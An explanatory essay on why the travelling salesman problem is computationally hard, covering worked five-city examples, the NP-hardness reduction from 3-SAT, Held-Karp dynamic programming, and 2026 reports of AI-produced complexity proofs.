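# Why the travelling salesman problem is computationally hard, and what that means for ideal decision makers

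## The problem, and how its difficulty is measured

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest route that visits each of a set of cities once and returns to the start, given the distance between every pair of cities. A handbook for travelling salesmen from 1832 included sample routes through Germany and Switzerland but no mathematics. In the 1930s Karl Menger, a mathematician in Vienna, stated the general problem and remarked that it can be solved by trying every order of the cities, but that he knew of no rule that needed fewer trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* list applications in microchip manufacture, X-ray crystallography and computational biology. They also describe the TSP as a particularly important example in the early years of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation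 a problem requires.

The problem also interests decision theorists because most difficult choices are difficult partly for lack of information, whereas the salesman has all the relevant information. The distances determine which trip is shortest, just as two numbers determine their product. He may still not know which trip that is, because he has to work it out, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every set of cities. An ideal decision maker, who always picks the best option given what it knows, would pick the shortest trip. It is unclear how relevant that ideal is to anyone who must first calculate the answer.

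A tour is a round trip that visits every city exactly once. An instance is one particular set of cities with their distances, while "the problem" means all the instances together. Difficulty, in the technical sense, is a property of the problem, not of a single instance. Any single instance has a fixed answer, so a program that only prints that answer solves it at once, however many cities it has, but is no use for other sets of cities. Complexity theorists therefore study methods that work on every instance.

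### Five cities and twelve tours

Take five cities, A to E, with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **C** | 5 | 3 | – | 6 | 3 |
| **D** | 6 | 4 | 6 | – | 9 |
| **E** | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 | – |

A round trip has no fixed starting point, so we can start each one at A. That leaves four choices for the next city, then three, then two, then one, which makes 24 orders. Each tour appears twice among them, once in each direction, so there are 12 different tours.

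| Tour | Distances | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-D-C-E-A | 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 | 19 |
| A-D-B-C-E-A | 6 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 | 20 |
| A-B-C-E-D-A | 2 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 6 | 23 |
| A-B-D-E-C-A | 2 + 4 + 9 + 3 + 5 | 23 |
| A-B-E-C-D-A | 2 + 6 + 3 + 6 + 6 | 23 |
| A-B-C-D-E-A | 2 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 4 | 24 |
| A-C-E-B-D-A | 5 + 3 + 6 + 4 + 6 | 24 |
| A-C-B-D-E-A | 5 + 3 + 4 + 9 + 4 | 25 |
| A-C-D-B-E-A | 5 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 | 25 |
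| A-D-C-B-E-A | 6 + 6 + 3 + 6 + 4 | 25 |
| A-B-E-D-C-A | 2 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 5 | 28 |
| A-C-B-E-D-A | 5 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 6 | 29 |

The best tour has length 19 and the mean is 24. (Each of the ten distances appears in exactly half of the tours, so the mean has to be half of their sum, which is 48.)

An obvious shortcut is always to go to the nearest unvisited city. Starting from A, the salesman goes to B, then C, then E. Only D is left, 9 from E, and returning from D to A adds another 6. The total is 23, four more than the best tour, which goes from B to D even though C is closer. Starting from B, the same rule does produce the best tour, B-A-E-C-D-B, but it gives him no grounds for thinking that 19 is the best possible total.

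### Why a large number of options proves nothing

For n cities the same counting gives (n−1)!/2 tours, where (n−1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n−1. Ten cities have 181,440 tours, and a machine that checks a billion tours a second can check them all in a fraction of a millisecond. The same machine needs 44 seconds for 15 cities, roughly two years for 20 cities, which have about 6.1×10^16 tours, and nearly ten million years for 25. A machine a thousand times faster would reduce the time for 20 cities to 17 hours, but it would still need almost ten thousand years for 25.

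The number of tours does not by itself explain why the TSP is hard, because an easier problem has even more candidate solutions. Suppose a company wants to connect every city to every other, directly or through cities in between, using as little cable as possible. The shortest network has no loops, since removing one cable from a loop would leave every city connected. A loop-free network that connects every city is called a spanning tree, and n cities have n^(n−2) of them. Five cities have 125 spanning trees and 12 tours. Twenty cities have about 2.6×10^23 spanning trees, more than four million times the number of tours.

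A planner can avoid going through them all by sorting the distances from shortest to longest, then going down the list and laying each cable unless it would close a loop. In the example, AB (2), BC (3) and CE (3) go in first. AE (4) stays out because it would close the loop A-B-C-E. BD (4) goes in, and 12 units of cable now connect all five cities. For twenty cities, a computer can sort the 190 distances and go through them once in no noticeable time.

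The procedure works because one connection in a tree can be swapped for another. If a shortest tree lacks AB, the shortest connection of all, adding AB creates a loop. Removing any other connection in that loop leaves a tree that is no longer than the original. So some shortest tree contains AB, and a similar argument covers each later step. This swap does not work for tours, because adding AB to a tour that lacks it gives both A and B three connections. Each must then lose one, which leaves two other cities one connection short, and whatever joins those two may be of any length. The greedy procedure can be adapted to tours by taking the shortest connection that neither closes a loop too early nor gives a city a third connection. It then picks AB, BC and CE, but has to finish with AD at 6 and DE at 9, which gives the tour of length 23 again.

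A large number of options makes listing them all slow, but a proof that the problem is hard has to cover every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Finding a tour, meeting a budget, proving that nothing is shorter

People use "solving" the TSP loosely for any of three tasks. The first is to find the shortest tour. The second is to answer the budget question of whether there is a tour no longer than L. In the example, the answer is yes for L = 20 and no for L = 18. The third is to prove that no tour is shorter than a given one.

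The budget question asks only for a yes or no, but anyone who could answer it quickly could also find the shortest tour quickly. The five distances of a tour cannot add up to more than 48, the sum of all ten, so the shortest length is a whole number between 0 and 48. If we ask about the middle of the range each time, every answer halves the range, and we find the length, 19, in at most six questions. We then test the ten connections one at a time. We raise the first connection's distance to 100, say, and ask whether a tour of length 19 still exists. If it does, the salesman can manage without that connection, so we leave its distance at 100. If it does not, we restore the old distance. After ten such questions, the connections that still have their old distances are exactly those of a shortest tour. The number of questions grows only moderately with more cities, so complexity theorists can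 work with the yes-or-no version without losing much.

The tour A-B-D-C-E-A has length 19, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out a shorter one among the other eleven. Listing every tour would do this for five cities, but there is a shorter argument. We assign the number 2 to A, 0 to B, 2 to C, 4 to D and 2 to E, then compare each distance with the sum of the numbers at its two ends. Nine of the ten distances are at least as large as that sum. The exception is CE, which has a distance of 3 and a sum of 4. Every tour has two connections at each city, so adding the sums along a tour counts each city's number twice. The five numbers add up to 10, so the total for any tour is 20. A tour can be shorter than 20 only if it uses CE, and then only by 1, so no tour is shorter than 19.

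Five numbers and ten comparisons are enough, so the list is no longer needed. This kind of evidence is called an optimality certificate, and it is usually a lower bound equal to the length of a known tour. Checking this one takes a minute, but finding suitable numbers takes some work, and for larger instances it can take an enormous amount.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had established that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. Their lower bound did not reach the length of Helsgaun's tour until 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, which proved that his tour was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on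 a single computer of the time. A dispatcher with a truck waiting would have been right to use the tour in March 2003, but would not yet have had grounds to call it the shortest.

### Polynomial time, P and NP

Complexity theorists compare methods by counting elementary steps and measuring how the count grows with the length of the input. For the TSP, the input is the table of distances, written out in digits. Two inputs of the same length may need very different numbers of steps, and by convention theorists use the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a method's worst-case time at size n as the largest number of steps it needs on any input of size n. A method can therefore be quick on nearly every instance a haulage firm will meet and still have a very long worst-case time.

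A method runs in polynomial time if its worst-case time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Going from 20 cities to 40 multiplies the work by eight if the steps grow as n³, but by about a million if they grow exponentially, as 2^n. Polynomial time, which the encyclopedia calls the touchstone of feasibility, is only a rough test of whether a method is practical. A method that needs n^100 steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while an exponential one may work well on small inputs. The convention still makes some sense, because polynomial methods can call one another as subroutines and the whole stays polynomial. For example, a polynomial method for answering one of the budget questions above would give a polynomial method for finding the shortest tour.

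P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method decides in polynomial time. The question "Is there a spanning tree no longer than L?" is in P because the sorting procedure answers it in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether the salesman's budget question is in P.

That question does belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. For the claim that the five cities have a tour no longer than 20, the evidence is the tour itself. The computer checks that each city occurs once, adds up the five distances and compares the total with 20. For a thousand cities, it adds a thousand distances. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and the name refers to an imaginary machine that always guesses the next city correctly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve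 a problem in polynomial time can check a yes answer without any evidence.

The definition covers only yes answers. When the true answer is no, as it is for L = 18, the evidence has to rule out every tour, as the five numbers did in the small example. No one knows whether every instance of the TSP has an optimality certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

The famous open question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be decided quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that he believes the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. His reason is the one the spanning trees suggest. A proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and "we have no real way to understand computation".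 A reader replied under the post that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. That seems a fair reply to his pessimism about a proof, though it doesn't address his belief that P and NP differ.

Recent announcements have not settled the matter either. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported faster algorithms for a logical puzzle that belongs to NP. Even if the reports are correct, as Eurasia Review explains, a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every fixed power of n, as two raised to the square root of n does.

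### Reductions, and what "NP-hard" means

Even without a proof that a problem is hard, one can prove that it is at least as hard as another problem by finding a reduction. A reduction is a fast translation of the other problem into this one, so that solving this one also solves the other.

Suppose the salesman wants the shortest one-way route through the five cities and may begin and end where he likes. We can find it by adding a sixth city, F, at distance 0 from all the others, and finding the shortest round trip through the six. Removing F from that round trip leaves the shortest one-way route through the original five, D-B-A-E-C, which has length 13. This translation adds only one row of zeros to the table, and it works for any number of cities. So anyone with a quick method for the TSP also has a quick method for one-way routes.

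This reduction turns the one-way problem into the TSP, so it shows that the TSP is at least as hard as the one-way problem. The reduction alone does not rule out that the one-way problem is much easier.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, meaning that each can be restated as a version of it. NP is the class of easily checkable problems, and it includes problems that don't involve cities or distances, such as colouring maps, satisfying logical formulas and, in Fortnow's example, determining whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Cook and Levin with discovering that such problems exist.

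The salesman's budget question is NP-complete. The proof starts from the problem of whether a network with missing roads allows a round trip at all. NP contains only yes-or-no problems, and the TSP itself requires a tour as its answer, so it is called NP-hard instead. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which all reduce to one another, so a polynomial method for any of them would give polynomial methods for all the rest.

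"NP-hard" is therefore a comparison between problems. It does not mean that the TSP takes exponential time, which nobody has proved. A polynomial-time algorithm for all instances of the TSP exists if and only if P equals NP. Neither answer to that question would settle what can be solved in practice, as Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity points out. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the classes might differ while existing programs still solve the cases people care about.

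Counting steps matters only if someone has to carry them out. Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), observed that computational efficiency is not an issue for an omniscient being, because it knows the consequences as soon as it knows the premises. He used the travelling salesman problem as an example of the opposite situation, where a best answer exists but computing it is impractical for all but small instances. An ideal decider always takes the best option given its information and spends no time or other resources on computing, so it can take the shortest tour as soon as it knows the distances. A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing steps, and may have to simplify its model of the situation to fit what Simon's earlier paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* called its "computing capacity".

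## Why finding the shortest tour is NP-hard

Proving that the TSP is NP-hard means showing that every one of the infinitely many problems in NP translates into it. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook proved that they all translate into a single problem about logical formulas, called satisfiability. A proof for the TSP therefore only has to translate satisfiability into distances between cities. Richard Karp completed most of that translation in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972), which lists 21 problems that are all as hard as satisfiability. The TSP is not on the list, but two of the problems concern round trips through a network, and these can easily be translated into it.

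### Cook's theorem

A logical formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes the formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is satisfiable, because it is true when x is true and y is false. Satisfiability belongs to NP, since anyone can check a proposed choice by working through the formula.

Cook's proof covers every problem in NP because it relies only on the problem having a program that checks evidence in polynomial time. A complete record of one run of that program is a table with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. The proof describes this table with true-or-false variables, so that one is true if cell 12 contains a 1 after step 40, another if it contains a 0, and so on. On a simple enough machine, the content of a cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells one step earlier,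 so a short formula can tie each entry to the row above it. Other parts of the formula fix the input and require the program to end by accepting the evidence, but leave the cells that hold the evidence free.

A choice of truth values makes this long formula true exactly when it describes a run in which the program accepts some piece of evidence. So for the salesman's budget question, the formula is satisfiable exactly when there is a tour within the budget. The program takes polynomially many steps, so the table has polynomially many entries, and a computer can write out the formula in polynomial time.

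The rest of the proof is easier with formulas in a stricter form. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or". In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", each with three literals. We can split longer clauses to fit this form. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "(a or b or u) and (not u or c or d)", where u is a new variable. If one of the original four literals is true, some value of u makes both new clauses true. If all four are false, one of the new clauses is false whatever u is.

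### From two clauses to a network of one-way roads

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads of a network that visits every stop exactly once. Karp reached it from satisfiability through several other problems. The construction below is a later textbook version, which starts directly from 3-SAT. We use this formula:

(x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

Each variable becomes a row of seven stops, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a road in each direction between neighbours. A junction above each row has one-way roads to stops 1 and 7 of that row. One-way roads lead from those two stops down to the next junction, or from the last row back to the first junction. A traveller who arrives at a junction has to cross the row below it in one direction or the other. Crossing from left to right means the variable is true, and crossing from right to left means it is false.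 Three rows allow eight round trips, one for each choice of truth values.

Each clause adds one more stop, outside the rows, that can only be reached by a detour. The detours for clause 1 are between stops 2 and 3 of each row, and those for clause 2 are between stops 5 and 6. Since clause 1 contains x, a one-way road leads from stop 2 of row x to the clause stop, and another leads from there to stop 3. A traveller crossing the row from left to right can make this detour, but one crossing from right to left has already been to stop 3 before he reaches stop 2, so the detour would only take him back there. For a negated variable, the two roads run the other way. The table shows which direction of travel along each row allows a detour to each clause stop.

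| | Row x | Row y | Row z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clause 1:** x or y or not z | left to right | left to right | right to left |
| **Clause 2:** not x or not y or z | right to left | right to left | left to right |

The network has 26 stops and 60 one-way roads. Suppose x is true, y false and z true. The traveller crosses row x from left to right and visits clause 1 between stops 2 and 3. He crosses row y from right to left without a detour. He crosses row z from left to right, visits clause 2 between stops 5 and 6, and then returns to the first junction. He could also have visited clause 2 from row y. If x and y are true and z is false, clause 2 is false, and he cannot detour to its stop from any of the three rows.

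If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. The traveller crosses each row in the direction that matches its variable's value, picks one true literal in each clause and makes the detour from that literal's row. Detours for different clauses are at different places in a row, so they don't conflict.

The converse takes more care, because a traveller might leave one row for a clause stop and come back into another row. Suppose he goes from stop 2 of row x to clause 1 and continues in row y. He still has to visit stop 3 of row x, which he can reach only from stop 2, clause 1 or stop 4. He left stop 2 for clause 1 and clause 1 for row y, so he must come from stop 4. He can then leave stop 3 only for stop 2, so his route runs 4, 3, 2, clause 1. Stop 2 was stop 1's only neighbour in the row, so he can visit stop 1 only by entering it from the junction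 above and leaving it for the junction below. Stop 7 then cannot use either junction, so he would have to both enter it from stop 6 and leave it for stop 6, which is impossible in a longer round trip. The other ways of switching rows fail for the same reason, though in some of them stop 4 is the one left with a single neighbour.

So in any Hamiltonian cycle, every detour returns to its own row, and the traveller crosses each row completely in one direction. We can read off truth values from the directions, and each clause contains a true literal because he has visited its stop. The formula is satisfiable if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. (Two clauses are too few to produce an unsatisfiable example. Each clause rules out one eighth of all choices, so at least eight are necessary.)

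### From roads to distances

The salesman's distances are the same in both directions, so we need to replace the one-way roads with two-way roads. We split each stop into three, an entrance, a middle and an exit, and join them in that order by two-way roads. A one-way road from P to Q becomes a two-way road between P's exit and Q's entrance. Each middle has only two roads, so every round trip has to pass through the three parts of a stop one after another. If the traveller goes through one stop from entrance to exit, the next road takes him to another entrance, so he goes through every stop in that direction. If he goes through one stop backwards, he goes through all of them backwards, and we can reverse the whole trip. The new network, which has 78 stops and 112 roads, therefore has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the old one does.

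We now turn the 78 stops into cities. The distance between two cities is 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does. Of the 3,003 pairs of cities, 112 are at distance 1. We ask whether any tour has a total length of at most 78. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, following it gives a tour of 78 steps of length 1, for a total of 78. Conversely, every tour has 78 steps, each of length at least 1. If the total is at most 78, every step has length 1, so the tour uses only roads and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

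The same recipe works for any network with n stops and a budget of n. With m variables and k clauses, the whole construction gives 3(m(3k + 2) + k) cities. This number grows polynomially, although 100 variables and 400 clauses already require 361,800 cities. A fast method for the budget question would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT and, by Cook's theorem, for every other problem in NP. Anyone who can find the shortest tour can answer the budget question by comparing that tour's length with the budget, so the TSP is NP-hard.

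In these instances, a route between two cities through a third has length at least 1 + 1 = 2, and no direct connection is longer than 2, so a detour is never shorter than the direct connection. The TSP is therefore still NP-hard when distances meet this condition, as ordinary travel distances do.

### From the budget question back to the tour

The five-city example showed how to find a shortest tour from budget answers, by halving the range of possible lengths and then testing the connections. The number of questions stays moderate for larger instances. With 1,000 cities and whole-number distances of up to a million, the shortest length is at most a billion, so halving finds it in about 30 questions. Testing the 499,500 connections takes one more question each. Trying the budgets one by one could take a billion questions, and each extra digit in the distances would multiply that number by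 ten, whereas halving needs only three or four more questions per digit.

The tests have to build on one another. Suppose four cities are all at distance 1 from each other. There are three tours, all of length 4, and each connection is missing from one of them. If we restored each distance after its test, we would conclude that every connection is dispensable. We therefore leave the distance of a dispensable connection raised above the length of the shortest tour. This rules out every tour that uses the connection, so later tests cover only the remaining tours. Finding a shortest tour thus takes at most a polynomial factor more time than answering the budget question.

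### Why a no is harder to prove

For the five cities, one tour can prove that a budget of 19 is enough, but no single tour can prove that 18 is too small. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose *no* answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is every tour longer than L?" belongs to co-NP because a single tour of length L or less proves that the answer is no. It is also one of the hardest problems in that class. If all its yes answers had short, checkable proofs, so would all yes answers to every other problem in co-NP, and NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ. If P equals NP, then NP also equals co-NP, because a program that decides a question in polynomial time establishes both yes and no answers. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would therefore also prove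 that P and NP differ.

Proving that 19 is the shortest length requires showing that some tour has length 19 or less and that none has length 18 or less. In *The Complexity of Facets (and Some Facets of Complexity)* (1984), Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class called DP for problems that combine one condition from NP with one from co-NP. They proved that "Is the shortest tour exactly L long?" is among the hardest problems in DP. It is therefore at least as hard as everything in NP and everything in co-NP. A short proof of optimality for every instance would again imply that NP equals co-NP.

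Finding the length of the shortest tour is a different task from confirming a proposed length. In *The Complexity of Optimization Problems* (1988), Mark Krentel measured the difficulty of finding it by the number of NP questions a polynomial-time computer would have to ask if each were answered instantly. To find the size of the largest group of mutual friends among 1,000 people, ten questions are enough, because the answer is between 1 and 1,000 and each question can halve the range. For a tour of 1,000 cities whose distances have 1,000 digits each, the same halving method takes more than 3,300 questions. Krentel proved that, unless P equals NP, no such computer can always find the shortest length with a number of questions that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. He also showed that finding it is as hard as any problem such a computer could solve with instant answers to NP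 questions. These results depend on distances with many digits. When all distances are 1 or 2, the shortest tour of n cities has a length between n and 2n, so a logarithmic number of questions is enough.

### Cities on a map

Finding the shortest tour is also NP-hard when the cities are points in the plane with straight-line distances between them. The construction above doesn't prove this, because it can require four cities that are all at distance 2 from each other, which is impossible in the plane. Michael Garey, Ronald Graham and David Johnson, in *Some NP-Complete Geometric Problems* (1976), and Papadimitriou, in *The Euclidean Travelling Salesman Problem Is NP-Complete* (1977), proved it with other constructions that do fit in the plane.

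In the plane, straight-line distances are usually square roots, which makes it harder to compare a tour's exact length with a budget. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787, so three digits are too few to tell which is larger. Longer sums can be far closer together. It has long been an open question whether polynomially many digits are always enough to compare such a sum with a budget. If they are not, adding up a tour's exact length may not work as a polynomial-time check. The exact version of the budget question is NP-hard, but because of this uncertainty it is not known to be in NP. The papers from the 1970s avoid the problem by rounding the distances.

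### What NP-hardness does not imply

The theorem concerns the worst case. The construction produces instances with rows, junctions and only two distances, unlike the ones a haulage firm would meet. Some families of instances are easy. If all the cities lie on a circle, for example, the shortest tour visits them in order around it.

NP-hardness also concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the instance, and has no consequences for instances of any fixed size. There are finitely many instances with up to 50 cities and three-digit distances, so a table of all their answers exists in principle, though it would be absurdly large. NP-hardness does not specify a number of cities at which the problem becomes hard, so it is consistent with the proof that Helsgaun's tour of 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest.

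Finally, NP-hard problems are slow to solve only if P and NP differ. Even a proof that they differ would rule out only polynomial methods, leaving room for a running time such as n^(log n), which is far below exponential. Firmer predictions need stronger conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have refuted.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed P versus NP as unsolved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review. Most complexity theorists have long expected the two classes to differ but have had little idea how to prove it. Michael Sipser, who worked on the problem in the 1980s, says there is "no road map" in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

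On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI posted proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns polynomials, which are expressions built from variables by addition and multiplication. The determinant of a square table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a larger square table, both use one product for every way of picking entries so that each row and each column supplies exactly one. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A 13-by-13 table already has more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simplifying such tables, gives the determinant in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the permanent.

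The permanent is closely related to tours. Let each entry of a five-by-five table stand for the connection from one city (the row) to another (the column). Each of the permanent's 120 products then contains one departure from and one arrival at every city. Of these products, 24 describe a single tour of all five cities, counting each direction separately, and the rest contain smaller loops or cities connected to themselves. Eurasia Review reports that the new papers also cover the polynomial that keeps only the tours.

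An algebraic circuit uses only additions and multiplications, and it may reuse intermediate results. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute in polynomially many operations, provided the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial. VNP contains the sums formed by taking a VP polynomial, setting some of its variables to 0 or 1 in every possible way, and adding the exponentially many results. Valiant proved that the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. So the two classes differ if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes initial progress toward a proof, made by Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas in 2021, but their result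 applies only to circuits with restricted patterns of additions and multiplications.

Anthropic's proof has no such restriction. It shows that circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n table must have a size of at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but slowly. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound would be n³ for a table with 134 million rows and would not reach n^10 until n was 2^1000. The best known circuits have a size of about 2^n, so the true minimum size could be far higher than either bound.

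Both companies also published versions of their proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checkers, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Lean can rule out a faulty step, but the encoded theorem might differ from the intended one, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warned about earlier proofs of this kind. A Lean check of the separation also does not necessarily cover the exact bounds in the papers. Aaronson said that he had understood only a little of the proofs so far, but he treats them as correct unless someone finds a problem. That seems reasonable for the statement VP ≠ VNP alone, since experts can compare the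 few short definitions it rests on with the Lean code long before they understand the proof.

Even if both proofs are correct, P versus NP remains open. Deciding whether a short tour exists does not require computing a polynomial that contains every tour. Ordinary programs can also do things that algebraic circuits cannot, such as comparing two distances and choosing the next step based on the result. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity gives an example of how much the two settings can differ. It is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a simple circuit of "and" and "or" gates true. The corresponding question for a VP circuit is whether its polynomial is nonzero, and a computer can answer that quickly, with a small chance of error, by plugging in random numbers. A proof that algebraic circuits are too weak for some task may therefore not apply to ordinary computers.

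Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and VP ≠ VNP brought it back up to 96%. He and Fortnow disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP will come. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), posted a day after the VP ≠ VNP news, Aaronson writes that he feels for the first time that a proof "is not far". He says this after describing several other new results, including OpenAI's claimed lower bound on the complexity of multiplying matrices, which he had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow thinks a proof is still far out of reach, because the new one supplies no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. His objection to the new proof is convincing, but his forecast is less so, because three weeks earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another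 Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had admitted that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding such proofs within five years, and said he had given up predicting what it would prove next.

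## How long exact methods take

Nobody has proved that the TSP needs more than polynomial time, so the only firm figures for solving time come from known methods. An exact method always returns a shortest tour, however long that takes. For arbitrary distances, the exact method with the best guarantee is still essentially the one published in 1962 by Richard Bellman and, independently, by Michael Held and Richard Karp. It handles 20 cities in under a second but needs about 130,000 years for 60. Listing every tour of 20 cities would take two years at a billion tours a second.

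### The table of Held and Karp

Suppose the salesman in the five-city example has left A, visited B and D, and arrived at C. He came either by A-B-D-C, which has length 12, or by A-D-B-C, which has length 13. Either way, he still has to visit E and return to A, and the remaining distance is the same, so he can rule out every tour that begins with the longer route. If he had visited ten cities between A and his current city, he could rule out all but one of the 3.6 million possible orders.

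The method, a form of dynamic programming, keeps the surviving routes in a table. Let d(i, j) be the distance between cities i and j. For a set S of cities other than A, and a city j in S, let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest route that starts at A, visits every city in S once and ends at j. Three rules give all the values:

- If S contains only j, then C(S, j) = d(A, j).
- Otherwise, C(S, j) is the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j), where i runs through the other cities in S.
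- The shortest tour has the smallest value of C(S, j) + d(j, A), where S contains every city except A.

The second rule works because the last step into j comes from some city i, and the route up to i must be the shortest one that visits the set's other cities and ends at i. The computer starts with sets of one city and works up to larger sets, so the values it needs are already in the table. Here are three of the table's fifteen rows for the example.

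| Set S | Ending at B | Ending at C | Ending at D | Ending at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B, D** | 10 | – | 6 | – |
| **B, C, D** | 15 | 12 | 11 | – |
| **B, C, D, E** | 17 | 18 | 14 | 15 |

The 12 in the middle row is the smaller of 10 + 3 (coming from B) and 6 + 6 (coming from D). The 15 at the bottom right is the smallest of 15 + 6, 12 + 3 and 11 + 9. Adding the distance home to each entry in the bottom row gives 19, 23, 20 and 19, so the shortest tour has length 19. This length appears twice because the tour can be travelled in either direction. To recover the tour, we follow the smallest sums back from E to C, then D, then B, then A.

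A set of k cities has k possible last cities, and for each one the method compares k − 1 routes. Over all the sets this takes (n−1)(n−2)·2^(n−3) additions, plus n − 1 for the return to the starting city. For five cities the total is 52, slightly more than the 48 additions needed to list the 12 tours. The method needs fewer additions than listing only when there are more cities, because the number of sets roughly doubles with each added city while the number of tours grows much faster. Researchers usually round the count up to n²·2^n, and the next table uses that figure.

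| Cities | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 4.2×10^8 | 0.4 seconds | 5 million |
| **40** | 1.8×10^15 | 20 days | 1.1×10^13 |
| **60** | 4.2×10^21 | 130,000 years | 1.7×10^19 |

Solving the problem for 40 cities takes 20 days. A machine a thousand times faster could solve it for only 49 cities in the same time. Memory is often the tighter limit. The full table for 40 cities takes up 43 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

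Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah's 1987 method does without the table. It tries every way of dividing the cities between the two halves of the tour, then treats each half in the same way. It needs very little memory but about 4^n steps, which would take tens of millions of years for 40 cities. Several papers from 2026 found better compromises between memory and time by filling in only part of the table. *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) explains one way, which is to colour some of the cities red at random and keep only the sets with a suitable mix of red and other cities. A single colouring usually loses the shortest tour, because one of the tour's partial routes has the wrong mix, so the method repeats this with many colourings. If memory grows as S^n and time as T^n, Held and Karp's method and Gurevich and Shelah's both have S × T = 4, and the new methods bring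 this down to 3.1861. They use less memory than Held and Karp's method but take longer.

### What has improved since 1962

For n cities with arbitrary distances, exact methods have improved very little. The best general improvement listed in *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the running time by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Miyamoto's paper (November 2026) confirms that no known classical method takes c^n steps for any c below 2, even ignoring polynomial factors.

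Faster methods exist for some special cases. In 2014 Andreas Björklund published a randomised test for whether a network with two-way roads has a Hamiltonian cycle. The test takes about 1.657^n steps, which for 60 cities is 80,000 times fewer than 2^60. Björklund also extended it to find the length of the shortest tour when the distances are positive whole numbers, but the running time is then multiplied by the sum of all the distances. The NP-hardness construction in the previous section used only the distances 1 and 2, so this factor is small and those instances can be solved faster than the general TSP. With 20-digit distances, the factor would cancel the gain for any number of cities one could hope to handle.

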